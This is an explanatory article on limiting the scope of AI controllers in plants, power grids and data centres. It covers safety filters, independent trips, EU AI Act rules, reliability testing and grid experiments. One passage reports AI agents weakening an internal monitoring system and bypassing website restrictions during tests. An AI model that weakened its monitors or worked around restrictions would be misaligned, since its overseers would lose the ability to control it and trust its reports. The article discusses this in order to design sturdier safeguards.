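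To apply the rule, the filter needs a model of the plant. Suppose consumers draw enough gas to lower the pressure by 0.4 bar per step, and every percentage point of inlet valve opening raises it by 0.02 bar:

next pressure = present pressure + 0.02 × opening − 0.4

The AI controller asks for an opening of 60%. The filter then does the following:

1. It predicts the next pressure, which is 8 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 8.8 bar.
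2. It compares this with the permitted 8.5 bar and finds that the command breaks the rule.
3. It looks for the closest command that obeys the rule, which is 45%, because 8 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 8.5.
4. It sends 45% to the valve.

If the AI controller had asked for 40%, the filter would have passed the command on unchanged.

This calculation fails if the sensor is wrong. Suppose the sensor reads 1 bar too low, so the true pressure is 9 bar when the reading is 8. The filter lets the reading rise to 8.5, 8.875 and 9.16 over the next three steps. The true pressure rises to 9.5, 9.875 and 10.16, so the vessel exceeds its limit at the third step, even though the filter's records show that every command obeyed the rule.

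A wrong plant model can do the same even if the sensor is perfect. Suppose the supply pressure has risen and each percentage point of opening now adds 0.04 bar instead of 0.02. The filter sends 45%, which the old model predicts will bring the pressure to 8.5 bar, but the pressure rises to 9.4. The rule then allows up to 9.55 bar. The old model predicts that pressure for an opening of 27.5%, but the true result is 9.4 + 1.1 − 0.4 = 10.1 bar.

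Engineers can allow for such errors by tightening the limit. If the sensor may read up to 1 bar low, they can set the filter's limit at 9 bar, and the true pressure will stay below 10. The tighter limit reduces capacity every day, even when the sensor is accurate. Engineers can also have the filter compare each prediction with the next measurement and hand over to a fallback controller when the two disagree. In the example, a reading of 9.4 where the model predicted 8.5 would reveal the problem one step before the vessel exceeded its limit.

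The rule also works only if some permitted command is safe. If a fire is heating the vessel, the pressure may rise too quickly even with the inlet valve shut, and the filter has no safer command to send. Finally, a filter enforces only the limits that someone has written as an h, so a pressure filter would not have affected the drifting purity targets in Rosenthal's experiment.

### A trip system that the AI cannot change

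Many process plants have a separate safety system that does nothing until a measurement crosses a limit, and then shuts the process down. The gas vessel might have a second pressure sensor, wired to a small logic unit that closes a second valve on the supply at 9.5 bar. The unit works the same way whether the pressure rose because the AI controller made a mistake, an operator did or the ordinary sensor failed.

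The AI controller should have no way to alter the trip's limit or switch it off. Separate wiring achieves this better than a password, but people can still undo the separation. In 2017, attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

How much protection a trip provides depends partly on the controller it guards against. Suppose the trip fails one time in 100 when needed. If the pressure reaches 9.5 bar once a year, the trip will fail to stop a dangerous rise about once in 100 years. If a new AI controller runs the vessel closer to the limit and the pressure reaches 9.5 bar ten times a year, the same trip will fail about once in ten years.

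Sharing parts can make the trip even less reliable. Suppose the trip uses the AI controller's sensor to save money, and one dangerous rise in ten happens because that sensor has failed. The trip misses all of those and one in 100 of the rest, or about 11 in 100 overall. That is about eleven times as many as the same trip would miss with its own sensor.

A trip also needs a safe state to put the equipment in, which for the gas vessel is a closed supply valve. A transmission line has no equally safe state, because disconnecting it pushes its power onto other lines, as happened when relays disconnected lines in 2003. Designers have to choose what the trip measures, so it protects against accidents they anticipated, though it can also stop an unanticipated chain of events that ends in high pressure.

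### Limits in equipment and limits in words

The same limit can be imposed by a sentence in a language model's instructions, a penalty during training, a line of code in a separate program or a metal stop. The table shows how a valve that should never open beyond 60% might still do so.

| Where the limit is | How the valve could still pass 60% |
|---|---|
| Written instructions to a language model | The model misreads the instruction or treats the situation as an exception |
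| A penalty in reinforcement learning | Opening the valve further earns more than the penalty costs |
| A separate program that adjusts commands | Someone changes the setting, or the AI has another way to reach the valve |
| A mechanical stop on the valve | The stop breaks or someone removes it |

The penalty can fail without any misunderstanding. Suppose a controller in training earns one extra point for every minute it runs close to the limit and loses 50 points each time it crosses the limit. If running that close leads to one crossing every two hours, the controller gains 120 points and loses 50 in that time, so training will favour a controller that regularly breaks the limit.

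Instructions are an even weaker restriction, as the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI found with their own language-model agents. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company said both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this. In the same month Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic classed most of this behaviour as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given.

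Some of the restrictions that Anthropic's models got around were technical, so putting a limit in software does not guarantee that it will hold. Blocking one route to a result leaves the others open. A limit on a valve should therefore sit at the last point before the motor, where every command has to pass, rather than in the one tool that the designers expected the AI to use.

Neither company's disclosure was about an industrial plant. The disclosures matter more for proposals to let language-model agents supervise plants than for a reinforcement learning controller with two outputs, one for each valve. That controller has no instructions to reinterpret and can act only through the valves, while an agent that can write code or use the plant's network has many more ways to act than its task requires. Removing that access makes the agent's scope narrow in practice and not only in its instructions.

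The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic restricted live internet access during its internal evaluations and added tools that detect and block unsafe actions. The tools blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them, but this is weaker evidence that they would block cases nobody has seen yet. The company also began removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and said that training alone might not prevent unintended actions.

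Instructions can still help. In Rosenthal's experiment, adding one line of instruction stopped the targets from drifting, and a clear instruction takes little effort to write. But an engineer who has to show that the valve will never open past 60% needs a limit that works even if the AI doesn't follow the instruction.

### Guidance and functional safety standards

CISA's voluntary guidance advises owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, keep a way to return to conventional automation and keep language models out of safety decisions. It leaves much to the owner's judgement, because it does not forbid AI control without a human in the loop and sets no maximum valve movement or minimum time for an operator to respond. It does recommend testing first on equipment built for tests, then on realistic systems that are not in production, and finally in the plant itself.

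Functional safety standards are more exact. The main international one, IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the gas vessel's trip. It defines four safety integrity levels. Level 2, for instance, means that a rarely needed trip fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 of the times it is needed. To show that a system meets a level, engineers calculate how often its components fail and follow prescribed methods for writing and checking software. Neural networks fit these methods badly because nobody writes their rules or can review them line by line. The standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

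Standards bodies have been trying to fill this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how to use AI in and around safety functions. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that could affect one indirectly, and AI separated well enough that it cannot affect one. An optimising controller with an independent trip could belong to the last group if the separation is good enough. The report describes methods but sets no requirements, and the committees responsible have been working on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to set some.

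These standards are not laws, but a regulator, a contract or an insurer can require an owner to follow them. CISA considers current international AI standards to be written largely for office IT, and warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. For now, the easiest way to comply is often to leave the certified trip system unchanged and keep the AI out of it.

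### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules for AI in infrastructure don't apply yet. The Act places its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, important digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These infrastructure systems are included because a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. A separate category covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

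An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both sets of duties. The duties for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance or automation, with no safety role, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

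The exception matters because the provider decides how to describe a product's purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the amendment, confirms that whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider has given it. Without the exception, a provider could avoid the duties by calling a dangerous controller an efficiency tool.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these definitions in May 2026, before the amendment was final. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an example from the guidelines, a program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Under the draft guidelines, the program is a safety component even if the supplier mentions only efficiency, because a fault could start a fire, cause an explosion or release carbon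 monoxide. The new exception uses the same reasoning, so the program would probably still count as a safety component.

The European Commission counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component. It also counts an AI that controls fire alarms in a data centre, because that function is directly about safety. It does not count an AI that predicts when infrastructure will need maintenance, because the prediction is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can operate safely without it.

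Narrowing a controller's authority does not remove it from the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the draft guidelines, because it does not change the system's purpose. An AI that only advises operators on water pressure could therefore have the same status as one that moves the valves. CISA, by contrast, treats the difference between advising and acting as central. Under the draft guidelines, some linked AI systems are also assessed together, including agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, so a supplier might not avoid the duties attached to high-risk systems by splitting one wide controller into several narrow ones.

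It is less clear how an independent trip affects the classification. An optimising controller on a gas network might be unable to hurt anyone as long as the trip works. The maintenance example suggests that other safeguards can keep an AI out of the high-risk category, but the gas appliance example suggests the opposite, since such appliances commonly have safety devices too. Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so a controller like the one at ENEOS would be high-risk only if it fell under the rules for regulated products.

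The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, but the authorities are likely to use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it does not prescribe a speed limit, a filter or a Simplex monitor.

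Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management in the companies that supply it. A supplier that builds a filter or a fallback controller today therefore has no recognised standard for showing that its design satisfies the Act.

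## Why a smaller task should leave fewer surprises

Engineers restrict AI controllers partly because they expect a smaller task to leave fewer surprises. A controller with a smaller task affects fewer parts of the plant and works in fewer conditions, so it can take part in fewer interactions. With fewer interactions to check, engineers can analyse and test a larger share of them, which leaves fewer failures for staff to discover while the plant is running.

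### Counting interactions

Suppose an AI controller's task involves ten parts of a plant, such as valves, pumps and heaters. Any two or three of them might affect each other in a way nobody planned, and ten parts form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If engineers cut the task to four parts, only 6 pairs and 4 groups of three remain. Cutting the number of parts by 60% therefore cuts the number of combinations by 94%, from 165 to 10. At one day per combination, a team could examine them all in 10 days instead of 165.

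The number of conditions shrinks in a similar way. If a controller reads six measurements and engineers divide each one's range into five bands, there are 15,625 combinations to consider. With three measurements, there are 125.

These counts are only a rough guide to danger, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A restriction that eliminates 94% of the combinations may therefore do little for safety if the ones that cause failures most often are among the remaining 6%.

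The count also depends on what engineers treat as a part. In a chemical plant, an AI's output could be the signal it sends, the movement of the valve, the flow through the pipe or the reaction downstream. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore recommend repeating an assessment with the boundaries between parts drawn in different places.

### How long a failure-free test has to last

Analysis will miss some interactions, so engineers also run tests. If a controller has the same independent chance p of a dangerous failure in every hour, its chance of running for n hours without one, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5% when p × n = 3. After n failure-free hours, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

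3 / n

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one unit. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same figure in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, and give 460,000 hours for 99% confidence. A hundred identical units could finish the 300,000 hours in about four months if they all ran in the right conditions. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470,000 hours at 95% confidence.

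For stricter targets, this kind of testing takes too long to be practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. It calculates that testing one copy would take more than a million years before the first failure was likely to appear, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

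Fixing bugs during the test does not shorten it enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They calculated that if that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of evidence. Even testing, good engineering practice and design analysis combined would often fall short by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought this conclusion still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was now whether the simulator was realistic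 and whether the program that checked the results was correct.

Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever setting one numerical limit for all software. They called it absurd to apply the same limit to a nuclear protection system, which can in principle be a few lines of code, and to air traffic control, which runs on huge layered systems. They urged engineers to favour designs that make evidence easier to collect, which is a good reason to prefer a narrow controller.

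A controller that acts less often can also be easier to test. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough even for their one-in-a-billion target. An AI controller that chooses one setpoint a day is therefore much easier to test in simulation than one that moves a valve ten times a second. However, programs that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and the simulator has to be accurate.

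### What narrowing adds to a test

Under the 3/n rule, a wide controller and a narrow one both need 300,000 failure-free hours to meet the same target, but the narrow controller's hours cover its conditions better. In a test of that length, a condition that occurs in one hour out of 10,000 gets only 30 hours. If the controller doesn't fail in those 30 hours, engineers can conclude only that it fails less than once every ten hours in that condition. If they exclude the condition from the operating domain, they no longer need more evidence about it.

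Zhao explains that software has no single reliability, because it depends on how often each situation arises in use:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of time in the condition × failure rate in it)

Suppose a controller fails once per 1,000 hours in freezing weather and never otherwise. At a test site where it freezes 1% of the time, the controller fails once per 100,000 hours and meets the target. At a colder plant where it freezes 20% of the time, it fails once per 5,000 hours. If the controller had to hand over to a conventional one whenever the temperature fell below freezing, it would have none of these failures at either site, but the conventional controller would have to work in the cold.

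Narrowing can also shorten the test if it gives engineers good reasons to trust the controller beforehand. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as American drivers. An earlier RAND study, which used no prior knowledge, calculated 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million would be enough if assessors were already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than American drivers, but 476 million would be needed if they were only 10% sure.

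The same arithmetic applies to a plant controller with a target of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. On one unit, the test would take about 75,000 hours, or just under nine years, with 90% prior confidence, and about 59 years with 10%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

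### Proofs for small controllers

Engineers can also prove some properties of small neural networks mathematically. One method works out every state the process could reach. For a water tank that overflows at 3 metres, the calculation might start with all levels between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, find the range of commands the network could give at those levels, then find the range of levels a minute later, and repeat this for each minute. If the range never reaches 3 metres, the tank cannot overflow in that time. But each step rounds the range outwards to be safe, so the range may eventually reach 3 metres even if the real tank never would.

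A recent medical example avoids this problem. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verified a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. The network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and one output, the dose. The proof rests on one rule:

present concentration + highest extra concentration from the next dose ≤ safe limit

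An automatic solver checked that the network obeys this rule for all permitted inputs. A second program, the proof assistant Rocq, checked that any controller always obeying the rule can never exceed the limit, however long the treatment lasts. A similar rule for the tank would add the present level to the largest rise possible before the next command.

The proof covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, and it simplifies the body to a single container of fluid. It also rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would pass.

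Other verified networks are also small. The controller in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), calculations of reachable states work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, and directly verifying planners with millions is intractable. That paper's method uses a large network to plan a robot's path and a small, verified controller to follow it.

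How hard a controller is to verify depends on the process it controls as well as the size of its network. Verifying a network alone is much easier than verifying it together with a process that responds nonlinearly, such as a distillation column. A small controller for a complicated plant may therefore be harder to verify than a larger one for a simple tank. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a faster method for analysing the network and the process together, but still describes scalability as the central problem.

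Even a small chance that a proof rests on a mistake can matter more than the risk it calculates. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of new airliner models that have all passed certification. If 90% of them have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but 10% have a one-in-100 chance, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of about

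0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in 1,000. Almost all of this risk comes from the 10% doubt. Strigini adds that experience without surprises gradually lowers it, and that a second, weaker safety argument limits it from the start. If that argument guarantees no worse than one accident in 10,000 flights even when the main claim is wrong, the initial risk falls to about one in 100,000. A mechanical stop on a valve could play this part for an AI controller, because it limits the damage even if the proof about the network is wrong.

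### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that the controller's limits hold. That depends partly on how engineers enforce them, but engineers may also be wrong about what the controller depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependency on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Anyone counting the software's interactions from its design would have missed its dependency on GPS.

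Engineers also have to assume that the tests resemble use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the 3/n rule requires the future mix of inputs to be identical to the tested one, not just similar. Some software, for example, has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If the test records never contain that combination but a new plant occasionally produces it, millions of failure-free hours are no evidence of how the software will behave when that happens.

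A narrow operating domain makes a close match easier to achieve. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) base their assessment on an "operational slice", such as one version of the software driving in a city in dry daytime conditions within a narrow range of speeds. They also found that records can be dangerously misleading if they show that a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger.

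Tests can also be too similar to count as independent evidence. A month of steady running is closer to one long test of a single condition than to 720 separate one-hour tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence between tests can significantly change what assessors may conclude. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that failure-free operation sometimes justifies less confidence than operation with a few failures, possibly because the successes may have come from tests that were all alike.

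A third assumption is that the dangerous interactions run through the controller. When engineers cut its task from ten parts to four, the other 39 pairs are still in the plant, and another controller or an operator has to manage them. If the owner instead divides the ten parts equally between two narrow controllers, each has 10 pairs to test, so the tests cover 20 of the 45 pairs. The other 25 pairs span both controllers, as do 100 of the 120 groups of three. Both controllers could pass a complete test while most of the plant's interactions went unexamined. In the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, failures spread through the grid, outside any one controller.

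Finally, the rest of the system has to stay as it was during the tests. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a driverless car needs if it completes its 69 million miles in one city and then moves to another. If assessors are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further testing. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the original test, because their strong prior confidence in the car does not fully carry over. The same calculation applies when a supplier updates the software.

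In a tightly coupled system, the assumptions most likely to fail are that the dangerous interactions run through the controller and that its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a tank holding six hours of supply sits between a distillation column and the unit that feeds it. If the owner installs a new controller that changes the unit's output every few minutes, the tank evens out the changes and the column's old test results remain useful. Without the tank, the changes reach the column within minutes and may create conditions that nobody tested, even though the column's controller and its scope have not changed. A mechanical stop on the column's valve would work equally well with or without the tank, but engineers chose its position for the plant they had tested, so it may not suit the new conditions.

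## Experiments and plant trials with restricted controllers

If a smaller task leaves fewer surprises, a restricted controller should fail less often than an unrestricted one doing the same job in the same system. Researchers have compared the two in simulated power grids. In trials on real equipment, they have instead compared a restricted AI controller with the operators or conventional controls it replaced. Those trials can show that a restricted controller works, but not how much the restrictions contributed.

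### A game between generators and load aggregators

The simulation that varies scope most directly comes from RAND. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled a grid as a game between generators, which pay to produce power, and load aggregators, which earn money by supplying it to consumers. They scored the whole grid by its social welfare:

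welfare = benefit from consumption − cost of generation − λ × |supply − demand|

The constant λ is large, so a mismatch between supply and demand is expensive for everyone.

At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it change how much power it produces or draws. Some operators lose their connection at random and have to keep their old plans. The chosen operator usually takes the action with the best payoff but occasionally a worse one. "AI-enabled" operators can choose any action, while the others can choose only actions close to their current one. The AI-enabled operators do not use a learned model, so the experiment tests the effect of how much freedom an operator has, whether a person or a machine makes its decisions.

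Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, with one, three, six, ten or twelve AI-enabled operators of each type. With one of each, welfare rose slowly to nearly the best possible value. With three of each, it rose faster and stayed there. (The text once gives this number as six, but refers to the chart for three.) With more, it rose faster still, but more of the runs then fell towards a much worse equilibrium. The paper shows this in charts but does not give the number of runs that fell.

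| State of the simulated grid | Approximate welfare |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 |
| One or three unrestricted AI-enabled operators of each type | −15,000 to −16,000 |
| AI-enabled operators limited to actions near their current one | −970,000 |
| Worse equilibrium | −4,500,000 |

Limiting the AI-enabled operators' actions made the runs stable, but they settled about 60 times further from the best value than runs with a few unrestricted operators. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a slightly looser limit might recover some of the loss. Other simulated advantages of AI, such as more reliable communications, may also have affected the restricted runs, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

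They attribute the falls to rare, large mistakes that the other operators could not correct. Suppose an operator sets a generator to 20 MW when it should produce 100 MW. If neighbouring operators can change their output by only 5 MW at a time, they need 16 moves to fill the gap, and some of those moves may be mistakes too. If the first operator had also been limited to 5 MW changes, one neighbour could have corrected the mistake in one move.

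The formula for choosing actions may exaggerate this effect. An operator's chance of taking an action is proportional to exp(T × payoff), where T sets how strongly it prefers actions with higher payoffs. If T is 5 and the operator has one action with a payoff of 0 and another with a payoff of −1, it takes the worse action 0.7% of the time. If it has 50 such worse actions alongside the better one, it takes one of them 25% of the time. An optimiser that evaluates its options correctly would not make worse choices because it had more options, although a learned controller with an inaccurate model might.

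The model itself is also in some doubt, because Tapia and colleagues adapted it from a game that other researchers published in 2020 and could not fully reproduce the original results. Both versions had a stable equilibrium at about −4.5 million, but only the adapted version also had a better state near zero. Tapia and colleagues did not have the original code, and their starting conditions or parameters may have differed. Their main finding is about runs falling from the better state to the worse one, so it depends on a state that the original game did not have.

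The simulation measures welfare, not accidents. It does not model overloaded lines or cascades, so a run that falls to the worse equilibrium represents an inefficient grid, not necessarily a blackout. The researchers also tested other AI advantages one at a time, such as faster decisions, and these did not cause similar falls. This supports their view that the range of actions was responsible, at least in this model. They recommend human oversight or keeping AI in non-critical positions, but they did not test either in the simulation.

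### Limits on when a grid controller may act

Most experiments with learned grid controllers use Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, held from 2019 to 2023, were based on Grid2Op. A controller had to keep a simulated grid running by switching lines, changing how equipment connects inside substations or adjusting generators. The run ended if part of the grid lost its supply or separated from the rest.

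Competitors restricted their controllers from the start. Zetto and colleagues report that the 2019 winner let its controller act only when lines were heavily loaded, and that every later entry copied this restriction. The winning methods changed almost every year, from imitation learning in 2019 to tree search in 2022 and reinforcement learning with expert rules in 2023. Several programs that used no reinforcement learning finished in the top three.

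The loading threshold limits when a controller may act, but not which actions it can take. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) used *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests designed with grid operators, to measure how much it helps. They trained controllers using three common learning methods, with and without a rule that the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Under a second rule, the controller instead used those periods to return the grid to its original layout. The table shows how much of a simulated month the grid survived on average.

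| Learning method and grid | No rule | Acts only above 95% | Also restores the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| DQN, 14 substations | 7% | 86% | 74% |
| SAC, 14 substations | 17% | 56% | 16% |
| PPO, 36 substations | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| PPO, 118 substations | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The comparison is fairly well controlled, because each row uses the same learning method on the same grid. The controllers with rules did better despite having fewer training steps. Every method had 48 hours of computing time, and the rules took up some of it. However, a controller that keeps a grid running for 28% of a month is far from good enough to use, so the rule's main success is on a grid much smaller than a real one.

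One reason for the improvement may be that unnecessary actions are dangerous in themselves. In Zetto and colleagues' tests on the 14-substation grid, a basic DQN controller kept the grid running for 89 five-minute steps, or about seven hours. With a controller that never acted, the grid ran for 847 steps, or almost three days.

### Removing actions

Giving a controller fewer actions did not always improve it. Zetto and colleagues tested a controller that plans ahead with tree search, using four different sets of actions on the same grid. The full set had 405 actions. Removing duplicates, which connect the same equipment in an equivalent way, left 203, and two stricter rules left 142 and 82. The controller learned fastest and most steadily with 203 actions. The researchers plotted these results but did not list the final survival time for each set, so it is hard to quantify how much worse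 the controller did with 82.

Their explanation is that the stricter rules removed unusual layouts that the controller needed when the grid was badly congested. Cutting the set from 405 to 203 removed no real options, but cutting it further to 82 did, including some that would have kept the grid running. An engineer who keeps only actions that look sensible on ordinary days could make the same mistake in a real control room.

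Restricting the controller's inputs, which its designers preferred, made training faster and more consistent but barely improved the final result. With only the loading of each line, the controller survived for 7,340 of 8,064 steps at its best, compared with 7,287 with all the available measurements. Changing the reward to a simple pass or fail helped more, raising survival from 7,486 steps to 7,937 in a separate comparison.

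Researchers usually reduce the set of actions to make learning possible, and any gain in safety is a side effect. In the larger grids of *RL2Grid*, a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) explains that many practical methods therefore reduce or reorganise the actions before or during training. Marchesini and colleagues used 72 hours of simulation to rank actions by how long the grid survived after each one, and allowed only the top-ranked actions in the easiest version of each test. A controller may do well with such a list because people and computers have already picked out good actions.

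### Filters and penalties

A filter blocks individual commands that would break a limit, without reducing the set of actions the controller can choose from. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a filter that simulates the next step and blocks any action predicted to overload a line. Each run lasted at most 200 steps. In the first set of tests below, a line failed and the controller had to operate the grid without it. In the second, the controllers ran on a larger grid that they had not been trained on.

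| Test and controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Small grid, learned policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid, two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid, learned policy alone | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Large grid, filter without two-level policy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Large grid, two-level policy alone | 200 | 98% | 0 |
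| Large grid, two-level policy with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the filter tripled survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits. When the filter vetoed an action, the controller did nothing, which is a poor fallback if the failed line has already overloaded the others. The two-level policy did much better and needed almost no vetoes, but Malik does not report how that policy performed without the filter in this test, so the filter's share of the improvement is unknown.

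On the large grid, every controller reached the 200-step cap (less than 17 hours if each step is five minutes), so the test was too easy to distinguish them by survival. Adding the filter to the simple policy slightly raised the peak loading. The paper also reads like a draft. It describes the filter-only controller as a trained policy in one place and a random one in another, and it still contains an instruction to replace its charts. The results justify little more than further testing of filters.

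In ordinary conditions, Malik's filter raised average survival on the small grid from 164 to 188 steps and increased the controller's reward by about a third. A filter may reduce performance on a grid that normally runs close to its limits, because it would have to block more actions.

Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO that was penalized for overloading lines or failing to supply customers. On the 14-substation grid, it was poor at keeping the grid running and overloaded lines more severely than the versions without these penalties. The researchers suspect the penalties made the task too hard to learn.

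Work on data centres has found similar results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitating an existing controller and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller trained with penalties, and still saved substantial power. But the two controllers differed in both how they were trained and whether their actions were corrected, so the correction may not explain all of the improvement.

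### Cooling systems in use

Google has used AI to help cool its data centres since 2016. At first, the AI only advised operators. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could do it itself. Google then gave the AI direct control and narrowed the range in which it could optimise, accepting smaller energy savings in exchange for safety.

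Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The data centre's own control system checked them again before acting. If the AI broke a limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could switch to conventional rules at any time.

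Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute this to the growing amount of training data. They don't report how often the automatic failover operated or how often staff took over, so their account gives no failure rate. Google changed the AI's authority and its range of actions at the same time, so it is impossible to tell what each change did.

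According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted the claim that the earlier advisory system cut cooling energy by 40%, because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. The paper also cites savings of 14 to 21% from a reinforcement learning system in another working data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) questions whether public evidence shows that Google's controller used reinforcement learning at all. This matters little for questions of scope, because the controller relied on learned predictions either way.

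*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better-documented trial in two commercial cooling plants, one at a university and one at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google developed the controller with Trane, which supplied the conventional controls. The controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, including temperature targets and which machines to run. It had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates.

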